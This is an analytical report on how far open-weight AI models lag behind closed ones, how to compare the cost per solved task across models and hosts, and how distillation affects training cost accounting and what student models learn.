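CAISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models fell from eight months with V4 Pro to six with GLM-5.2, but the drop may owe as much to a change in tests as to the model. The GLM-5.2 assessment did not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly. Of the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher on CTF-Archive-Diamond and within about 2 points of V4 Pro on the rest.

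The setup also affected scores. CAISI used Zhipu's recommended prompt for the maths problems, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. For the capability tests, it ran the strongest closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is a fair way to measure ability, but ordinary customers can't buy those versions.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had a lag of six months overall but only four in security work. It used the same method for both, and the security figure comes from a separate rating on which GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

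In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI in a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's security skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks the model above GLM-5.2 and well below the best closed models. The overall rating has a wide margin of error because it rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. The assessment came out a few days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, so it describes the version Moonshot was hosting. A second government's participation makes the result more credible, but the UK is a close ally of the US, and an evaluator from a country with no leading AI company of its own would add more credibility.

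### Why estimates of the lag differ

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates for 2026 range from about two to eight months. The estimates for GLM-5.2 are the clearest evidence that the result depends on the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2's lag is about six months.

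| Estimate | Models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April | Nine benchmarks, two held-out | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June | Similar suite without ARC-AGI-2 | about 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January to May | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average |
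| Mozilla | Trends in open and closed models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |

The figures differ partly because they are based on different tests. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. Epoch's index is also less detailed than CAISI's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the method behind Epoch's index, uses each benchmark's average score because results for single tasks are often unavailable. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight.

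The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. Epoch AI re-estimates its index many times from resampled scores and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of those samples. Under this lenient rule, the average lag is four months. If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months.

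The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. That is just above GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.0, and below Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scores 153.5. The lag is over eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

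The choice of end date can also change the measured lag. Raschka counts from the first public closed model with at least the same score to the day the open-weight model's files came out, which gives 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting to the launch of Moonshot's API would give 52 days. By 3 December the lag had risen to 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

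Sampling error has a much smaller effect than the choice of method. On CAISI's scale, the best closed models rose by about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month, so V4 Pro's margin of error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress. A published margin of error covers only the uncertainty within one method.

Mozilla started from a different kind of measurement. METR, an independent evaluator, measures ability by how long a task takes a skilled person. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, sets out the steps: find the human time for each task, run the model on all of them, fit a curve of success against time, and read off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon, h. For a task that takes a person time t:

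**p = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))**

This again uses item response theory, with the logarithm of the time humans take as the task's difficulty. The slope β describes how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

In Mozilla's fit to METR's data, closed models have a horizon 1.74 times that of open-weight ones. If closed models double their horizon every 5.5 months, open-weight models lag by 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or 4.4 months. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. Mozilla also overstates its result by saying that either kind of model "does the job" below eight hours and that neither does beyond twelve. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, and by definition a model fails half the tasks of that length. If the slope of the model's success curve, β, were 0.6, a value chosen here only as an example, the model would reach 80% success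 only on tasks shorter than about two and a half hours.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones also depends on the kind of task. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that a single number hides which abilities open-weight models have matched. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of four months overall, six to seven on security and about seven on a test of reading photos of furniture assembly. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on narrow security tasks and seven months behind on longer ones. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, comparable to a closed model from June. This lag of about five months on security is more than twice Raschka's figure for the same model on a general index.

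All these estimates leave out unreleased models, so they probably understate how far ahead the closed developers are. A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. V4 Pro came out one day after GPT-5.5, and its eight-month lag behind the closed frontier corresponds to odds of 12 or 14 to 1.

SemiAnalysis doubts that one set of benchmarks can measure the lag over several years, because developers improve on each benchmark until it no longer separates models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and use different tests for each. They ran most of the tests themselves, and served the older open-weight models with software and hardware from the time. They found that open-weight models matched the first leading closed model of each new era in half the time it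 took in the previous era. This catch-up time differs from the lags above, because closed developers keep improving while others catch up with that first model. The halving is not yet strong evidence of a trend, because three eras allow only two comparisons and the benchmarks were chosen partly by personal taste.

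## Comparing the cost of finished tasks

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive per finished task if it reasons at length, makes many tool calls, or often fails and has to start again.

### Why cheap tokens can lead to large bills

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and hosts charge for that text as output. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, gave the same competition maths problem to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both solved it with final answers of about the same length, but including reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 12,335. At $14 per million output tokens, GPT-5.2's output cost about 1.4 cents; at $3 per million, Gemini's cost about 3.7 cents.

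Chen and colleagues compared eight models on nine sets of questions and found that the model with the lower list price had the higher total bill in 21.8% of comparisons. The share rose to 32% in a revised version of the paper that added agent tasks. On those tasks, one model could take ten times as many turns as another. These figures don't account for the quality of the answers. In the most extreme case, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5, but Haiku seems to have run without extended reasoning, so its lower cost may have come with worse answers.

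The same thing can happen with open-weight models. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a study of routing requests between models, Alibaba's small Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per request than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, even though its input price was the same and its output price was lower.

Models with low token prices are often still cheap per finished task, though. *TLA-Verus* (2026) tests models on computer-checked proofs about programs. On one set of tasks, Qwen3.8-flash used more reasoning tokens than any other model, about 218,000 per attempt. It still had the lowest cost per solved task, at $0.50, compared with $3.65 for Claude Opus 5 and $8.37 for Claude Sonnet 5.

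### Cost per solved task

**Cost per solved task = total spending on all attempts / number of tasks solved**

With one attempt at each task, the cost per solved task is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $0.80 per solved task, while one that costs $0.60 and succeeds 80% of the time costs $0.75. A gap this small could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks, the first model's true success rate could plausibly be between 40% and 60%, which puts its cost per solved task between $0.67 and $1.00.

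*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) applies the same formula to a single problem. If a model solves the problem with probability p and each attempt is independent, it needs 1/p attempts on average. If it never solves the problem, the cost is infinite. For example, in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), the open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5 solved none of 30 terminal tasks, so their low token prices did not lower the cost of a finished task.

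A benchmark's average can hide such problems. If the model with a 50% success rate always solves the same half of the tasks, retrying the others raises the cost without solving any more. The success rate should therefore appear next to the cost per solved task.

The formula also leaves out what a failure costs beyond the tokens. If a person has to finish every failed task at $20 each, the cheaper model costs an average of $10.40 per task ($0.40 plus half of $20), and the other costs $4.60. When human work is this expensive, the success rate affects the total far more than the token price does.

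Some failures also do damage. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 84.2% of 690 office tasks at 1.7 cents per task, or about 2 cents per solved task. But it took a wrong action, such as sending an email to the wrong person, on 12.8% of tasks. If each mistake cost $1 to fix, that would add about 13 cents per task, more than seven times the token cost.

For work that has to succeed every time, *Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the total cost of three attempts at every task by the number of tasks the model solved on all three. By this measure, Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo cost $0.58 per such task and GPT-5.4 cost $2.69, although GPT-5.4 was only slightly more reliable (60.2% against 57.1%).

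### CAISI's comparison of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also compared the model's costs with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI left out PortBench because its cost method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run. These were the suite's only held-out benchmarks, so the cost comparison uses only public tests.

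For each benchmark, CAISI averaged the cost over the tasks that both models solved, so neither model could look cheap by giving up early. In *Using Braintrust to eval agentic setups from large-scale Hugging Face data*, Wang (2026) found that GPT-4.1 looked 10 to 100 times cheaper than other models by token use, but on hard tasks this was because it failed early. Braintrust sells evaluation software. A language model graded the runs, so the success rates are approximate.

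CAISI's method leaves out the money each model spent on tasks that it or the other model failed. This matters most on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the security benchmark, where each model solved only 32% of the puzzles. Suppose two models solve the same 32 puzzles out of 100:

| | Cost of each success | Cost of each failure | Cost on tasks both solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $1.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $9.50 |
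| Model B | $1.20 | $2.00 | $1.20 | $5.45 |

On the tasks both models solved, A is 17% cheaper, but its cost per solved task is 74% higher. Leaving out failed attempts could favour either model. Wang found that coding agents used more tokens when they failed, while customer-service agents used fewer. Failures probably had much less effect on the maths benchmarks, where both models solved at least 90% of the problems.

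Using only one reference model is a bigger weakness. CAISI excluded American models that scored significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Using these criteria is better than picking a rival by hand, and V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini have similar overall ratings. But filtering by token price can exclude a model that costs less per task. In the first version of the price-reversal study, Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice the list price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its total bill was a third lower.

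GPT-5.4 mini may also be easy to beat on price, since *WorkBench Revisited* found that a cheaper open-weight model completed more tasks. CAISI's results therefore support the claim that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, but not CAISI's broader claim that V4 Pro costs less than other models of similar ability. A plot of the cost and success rate of every model in the evaluation would be more useful.

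The outcome can also change quickly as new models come out. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that a smaller American model cost about 35% less than DeepSeek V3.1 in CAISI's 2025 evaluation.

### How cached input can reverse the order

CAISI used the developers' list prices, in dollars per million tokens:

| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
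|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

If none of the input is cached, a million input tokens cost $1.74 with V4 Pro and $0.75 with GPT-5.4 mini. If 99% is cached, they cost about $0.03 and $0.08. The two models' input costs the same when about 94% of it is cached. Coding agents often have cache rates close to this, so a small difference in the rate can change which model has cheaper input.

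Output also adds substantially to the cost of a task, even though agents produce little of it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured the token use of coding agents and priced it at Kimi K3's rates. Cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but 27% to 38% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost.

With the same mix of tokens at CAISI's prices, a million tokens would cost $0.25 with V4 Pro and $0.28 with GPT-5.4 mini at low reasoning effort. At maximum effort, they would cost $0.15 and $0.21. V4 Pro would therefore be 9% to 25% cheaper if both models used the same number of tokens, but it would lose this advantage if it used a third more than GPT-5.4 mini.

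CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips but priced the tokens as if it had used DeepSeek's API. Its page on V4 Pro doesn't show how much of the input CAISI counted as cached, so outsiders can't recalculate the result for a different cache rate. A tester should record the fresh input, cached input and output tokens of every attempt, including failures. Anyone can then recalculate the cost for new prices or a different host.

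Caching also affects which harness is cheaper, so a harness that saves money on one host may cost more on another. *Think or Remember* (2026) compared agents that keep their earlier reasoning in the conversation with agents that drop it. On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks, dropping the reasoning made three of four Qwen3 models cost 1.7 to 1.9 times as much, with no clear difference in success, because the models wrote more afterwards and output is expensive. When the paper repriced matched runs as if the host had no caching, dropping the reasoning became cheaper.

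### Funnel's trial of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8

More tool calls can cancel out the advantage of a faster model. The software company Funnel compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 in its internal data agent (armincat, 2026, *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times*). Funnel randomly assigned each new task to one of the models and kept that model for any follow-up work, so neither should have had systematically easier tasks.

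GLM-5.2 averaged 7.8 seconds per model call, compared with 18.1 for Opus. But its tasks took 14% longer, and it made 66% more tool calls, averaging 19 per task against 11. If each tool call followed one model call, GLM-5.2 would have spent about 148 seconds per task on model calls and Opus about 199. In that case, GLM-5.2's tasks must have taken longer because it spent more time waiting for tools. A wait of about 12 seconds per tool call would explain the 14% difference.

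Extra calls also raise the bill, because each one resends the agent's growing history. If every step adds the same amount of text, an agent that takes 19 steps processes 2.9 times as much input as one that takes 11. Caching makes most of this input cheap, so the bill would rise by less than that.

A few extreme runs may have raised GLM-5.2's average number of calls per task. In one, it ran the same successful database query 113 times, and in another, 254 times. If Funnel gave the model 100 tasks, those repeats would account for almost four of its 19 calls per task. armincat doesn't report the number of tasks, the success rates or the bills, so we can't tell from the trial which model cost less per solved task.

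In one of these runs, GLM-5.2 was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows. Some of Funnel's saved instructions also named database tables that did not exist. armincat mostly blames the harness, though Opus worked around most of the same faults. The trial is good evidence of what can happen when a company puts a new model into an existing system, but weaker evidence of how GLM-5.2 would perform in a well-built one. Funnel has since moved to GLM-5.3. A buyer running a similar trial should stop agents that keep repeating the same call, and report the median as well as the average.

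### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its closed rivals

Artificial Analysis publishes a cost per task for each model on its Intelligence Index. For each benchmark, it adds up the cost of input, cache use, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It weights the results as the index does. The task count includes unsolved tasks, so the figure is not a cost per solved task. Dividing it by the index score would not fix this, because the index is not a simple success rate. It includes a rating from head-to-head comparisons and a measure of how often models avoid making up answers.

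In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the benchmarks for version 5. The costs below are for one task on each version:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, version 4.3.2 | Cost | Score, version 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | $5.98 | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 53 | $3.26 | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (max) | – | – | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | $2.11 | 46 | $3.68 |

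The newer Kimi figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* page, which uses a minor update of version 5. The older Opus figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

Models with the same list prices can cost different amounts per task. K3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol both list at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as Willison pointed out at launch, but K3.1 Pro cost 2.9 times as much per task on the new index and scored 9 points lower. It must have used more tokens or had less of its input charged at a cheaper cached rate.

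K3.1 Pro does better against Opus 5.5, costing a little over a third as much per task on both versions of the index. Its uncached input and output tokens are half the price, and on the older index it used 150 million output tokens to Opus's 260 million. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens for both models because Anthropic discounts it more, so K3.1 Pro's price advantage will be smaller on work that resends a lot of text. K3.1 Pro also scores 12 points lower than Opus on the new index.

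Comparing every model at maximum effort can be misleading. At low effort, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task instead of $10.04, but its score falls from 58 to 35. GPT-6 Astra looks more expensive than Kimi K3 when both run at maximum effort, but on the older index, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 46 points at low effort for $0.82 per task. Kimi K3 scored 44 at maximum effort for $2.00 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Kimi K3*. The fairest comparison uses the cheapest setting of each model that reaches the success rate the buyer needs.

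Which model costs less can also depend on the type of work. Chen and colleagues paid $68.70 for GPT-5.2 and $41.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, but $6.19 and $9.45 on competition maths. The average cost also changes with the mix of tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, less than half its cost on version 4.3.2 of the index, so costs from different versions are not comparable.

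Some buyers will also pay to save time. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task, on average, as Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work for agents. Kimi K3's average was one of the longest Artificial Analysis had recorded. The "Highspeed" version of K3.1 Pro costs $4.42 per task, 20% more than the standard version, and reduces the average time from about 39 minutes to 17.

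### Prices and computing costs

All of these figures are based on what customers pay. Because prices also depend on margins, discounts and subsidies, they are poor evidence of how much computing a model needs.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3, but Franzen reports that Moonshot charges a third less per token for it. Better serving software may have made the model cheaper to run, or Moonshot may have accepted a smaller margin to win customers.

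Competition can move prices much faster than hardware improves. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much as other models to costing about half as much within two quarters, and attributes the change to DeepSeek-R1. It also argues that open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge.

With an open-weight model, a buyer can measure the computing cost directly by running it on rented chips:

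**Computing cost per solved task = number of chips × hourly price per chip × hours / tasks solved**

For example, K3.1 Pro needs at least sixteen Nvidia B200 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour. If the model completes 40 attempts in an hour and solves 30 tasks, each solved task costs $1.60. This is an upper bound on the computing cost at that chip price, because better software or a higher load could only lower it. The tester should run enough tasks at once to keep the chips busy, or the bound will be too high to be useful.

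If the same tasks cost $3.00 each through Moonshot's API, the price is at least 1.9 times what the computing needs to cost. If they cost $0.80, Moonshot may be subsidizing them, or it may run the model more efficiently, since it has more users to share each chip and probably reuses more of its cache. A subsidy would be a better explanation if the API price were also below the cost on the best system anyone had measured, calculated with what a large owner pays for its chips.

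Outsiders can't measure how much computing a closed model uses per task because they can't run its weights. GPT-6.1 Sol's lower cost per task doesn't prove that it needs less computing than K3.1 Pro, since OpenAI may be taking a smaller margin. For the same reason, a developer can use prices to show that its open-weight model is cheaper to buy than a closed one, but not that it needs less computing. Two open-weight models are easier to compare because the tester can run both on the same chips and count chip-hours per solved task.

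## What distillation adds to ability and hides in cost

A tester can measure what an open-weight model costs to run by counting chip-hours, but can't measure what it cost to create that way. Distillation makes the cost of creation easy to underestimate, because the developer may count only the student's training, not the teacher's. It also makes ability harder to judge, because a student may match its teacher on familiar tasks but do much worse on others.

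Developers can use their own models as teachers. Some train separate specialists in areas such as maths and coding, then distil them all into one model, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026).

### Four ways to train a student

The most informative method is to match the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary training, a model learns only which token came next in a text. A teacher instead supplies a probability for every possible next token, for example 90% for "Paris" and 6% for "Lyon", so the student also learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The developer adjusts the student's weights to shrink the difference between the two models' probabilities. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

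**KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)**

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token.

In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, so the student gets corrections to its own mistakes. Most versions use the reverse KL, which swaps p and q in the formula.

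Neither kind of matching is possible with an API that returns only text. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues noted in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that the closed APIs of the time hid next-token probabilities. If an API reveals probabilities for a few top tokens, a student model can be trained to match the teacher's probabilities approximately. Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher can see the probabilities for every token.

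Training on answers needs only text. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the replies and trains the student to predict them token by token. Any API makes this technically possible, even if the provider's terms forbid it. Gudibande and colleagues didn't need the API for their broadest dataset, because most of it came from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

Training on reasoning works the same way, except that the saved text also includes the teacher's reasoning. This requires access to the full reasoning, so if a closed API returns only a summary, the student can learn only from that summary.

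A developer can also train a student on recorded agent sessions. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a session as a system message, a task description and a series of actions, each paired with what the environment returned. The student learns to predict each action from everything before it. This is also possible when the teacher is behind a closed API, because the customer's own harness runs the tools and can save every command and result, but the recording will lack any reasoning the API hides.

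### Running cost and training cost

The computing a distilled model needs per token doesn't depend on which model taught it. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and the resulting model needs the same memory and arithmetic per token as the original Qwen model. It may still need more computing per task if it has learned to reason at length. A tester can measure computing per token and per task without knowing anything about the teacher model.

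Training cost is different. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a formula for the total. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token a model processes, it becomes:

**Total operations ≈ 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D + 6 × T × E**

S and T are the student's and teacher's active parameter counts, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and E is the number the teacher trained on. The three terms cover training the student, running the teacher to produce probabilities, and training the teacher.

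Suppose a student with 8 billion active parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 100 billion active parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, running the teacher takes 2 × 10²³, and training the teacher took 9 × 10²⁴. A developer who reports only the student's training has counted about half a percent of the total.

Leaving out the cost of training the teacher is reasonable if the teacher already exists and has other uses. But the student's low cost doesn't show that anyone could reach the same ability from scratch for that amount. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a developer needs only one model and has to train the teacher too, ordinary training gives a better model for the same total computing. Distillation is more efficient when a teacher already exists or will have many students, up to an amount of computing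 that rises with the student's size. They tested models with up to 12.6 billion parameters on predicting web text, so the results may not hold for agent skills.

### Checking DeepSeek-V3's training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough numbers to roughly check the model's training cost. The model has 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek says it pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s.

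Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two process the token, as in ordinary use, and about four work out how to adjust the weights.

**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

Since 2.664 million hours is 9.6 billion seconds, each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. An H800 can in theory do about 990 trillion per second at 16-bit precision and 1,980 trillion at 8-bit. DeepSeek mixed precisions, including 8-bit, so it achieved between 17% and 35% of the chips' peak speed, which is plausible for a large training run. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, the run would have taken 54 days, which is consistent with the reported time of less than two months.

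This kind of check can catch an impossible claim. Even at full eight-bit speed, the work would have taken about 460,000 chip-hours, so a claim of 200,000 would have been false. But the check can't confirm the numbers DeepSeek supplied. If the model had trained on 30 trillion tokens in the reported number of hours, the chips would have run at about 35% of their eight-bit peak, which is also believable.

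*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar result, with 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours. It uses a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter instead of DeepSeek's token count. That rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so the close match for a mixture of experts is probably partly luck.

DeepSeek's published cost of $5.576 million is the total of 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The total adds 119,000 hours for extending the context window and 5,000 for post-training to the pretraining hours. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Because it is simply hours multiplied by rent, it also leaves out:

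- salaries
- the cost of collecting and cleaning the training data
- any difference between the assumed rent and what DeepSeek really paid for its chips, including time when they were idle
- the training of the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training

Leaving out the teacher's cost probably makes little difference here. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. If V3's teacher needed about as many hours, including them would raise V3's total by 5%. The research and failed experiments could be a much larger omission, but DeepSeek gives no figure for them.

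R1's own cost figure, $294,000, is more misleading when quoted alone. DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, which cost $5.57 million by the same accounting, so the $294,000 is only about 5% of the combined cost. It also excludes preliminary experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

SemiAnalysis' *deepseek debates* estimates that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. DeepSeek shares those chips with the investment firm High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, serving models, research and training. So neither the $5.6 million nor the $1.6 billion is the full cost of developing V3. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes the confusion mainly to the public, since DeepSeek had said that its figure was incomplete.

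The $4.6 million training cost that news reports gave for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has much weaker support. Willison traces it to CNBC, which quoted an unnamed source. In *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025), chief executive Yang Zhilin said the figure "is not an official number" and that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments are a major part of it. An outsider would need at least the chip-hours and token count behind the figure to check it as above.

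### What students learn

Early distilled models copied their teacher's style more than its ability. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's. On tests of knowledge and coding, however, the models did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse. Their answers were confident and well organised, so raters could easily have missed the mistakes. Training on 6,000 examples that resembled one factual test did raise scores on that test substantially, but the gains were limited to similar questions.

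Those student models were small and learned from short answers. Training on long reasoning works much better, at least in maths, science and coding. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples produced with R1 and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training favours those that score well.

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
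|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model's average is 13 points higher. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral in which the advantage was less than 2 points, so the benefit depends heavily on the models and the training. DeepSeek's comparison also doesn't count R1's training as part of the distilled model's cost.

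A small student model's gains can be very uneven. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, outscored OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on AIME 2024, 28.9% to 9.3%, but trailed it on GPQA-Diamond, 33.8% to 49.9%.

One reason for this unevenness may be that some forms of distillation pass on skills more easily than facts. Tang and Yang (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*. The facts were invented tables that randomly turn two digits into a third, and the skill was combining results from separate branches of a calculation. Student models averaged 79% on calculations with new structures when their teacher had this skill, and less than 1% when it did not. When the teacher's advantage was extra facts instead, its students answered 13% of questions about those facts correctly. On real benchmarks, on-policy distillation raised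 competition maths scores by 6.5 points but did not improve factual recall.

Tang and Yang used the reverse KL. Switching to the ordinary KL restored most of the factual learning. The formulas suggest that this is because the reverse KL gives little weight to answers that the student gives a very low probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while the student gives it 0.1%. A training step with the ordinary KL pushes the student towards the right answer more than 80 times as hard as a step with the reverse KL.

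Distillation can also make a student worse at unfamiliar tasks. Wang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-32B into Qwen3-8B using narrow sets of maths problems. The student reached 99% of its teacher's score on the easier tests. On harder competition problems, it fell 3 points below its score before distillation, even though the teacher was generally better at them.

Students of specialist teachers lost 8.6 points on the harder problems, but this figure is less informative because Wang and colleagues partly selected tests on which the teachers did badly. They classed a test as unfamiliar if any specialist had lost at least 3% of its original score on it. Training on broader data with a capable teacher removed the loss.

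By contrast, in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), ordinary on-policy distillation on maths alone raised a student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, from 38.9% to 54.4%, above its teacher's 51.8%. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell by 0.4 points, which may be noise. The results are compatible if distillation helps most where a student has room to improve. This student began at 39% on the science test, whereas Qwen3-8B already averaged about 79% on the harder maths problems.

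### What students learn from agent sessions

A stronger agent is not always a better teacher. For *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected about 8,100 successful sessions from each of four teachers, using the same tasks and harness. They then trained two sizes of Qwen3 on each teacher's sessions and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

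| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per session | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

Students distilled from the strongest teacher scored lowest. A 5-point gap on 89 tasks is only four or five tasks, but DeepSeek-V3.2 also ranked first as a teacher with the smaller student and in a second comparison that excluded sessions with error messages.

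Yang and colleagues attribute the result to how often each teacher inspected a file or folder before acting on it. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for 13.4% of its actions and Opus for 2.5%. Hiding the inspection steps from the larger student during training lowered its score from 20.6% to 13.8%. That makes the explanation credible, though it also removed about 40% of the material the student learned from.

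It is less clear whether students benefit from seeing mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) argues that a failed decision paired with its correction can show a student how to repair errors. But Yang and colleagues found that longer successful sessions, which contained more errors, produced slightly weaker students than shorter ones. Students may need a clear correction to benefit from an error.

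Whether agent skills carry over to other work depends on the training tasks. *Hybrid-Gym* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of recorded sessions by training the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on each.

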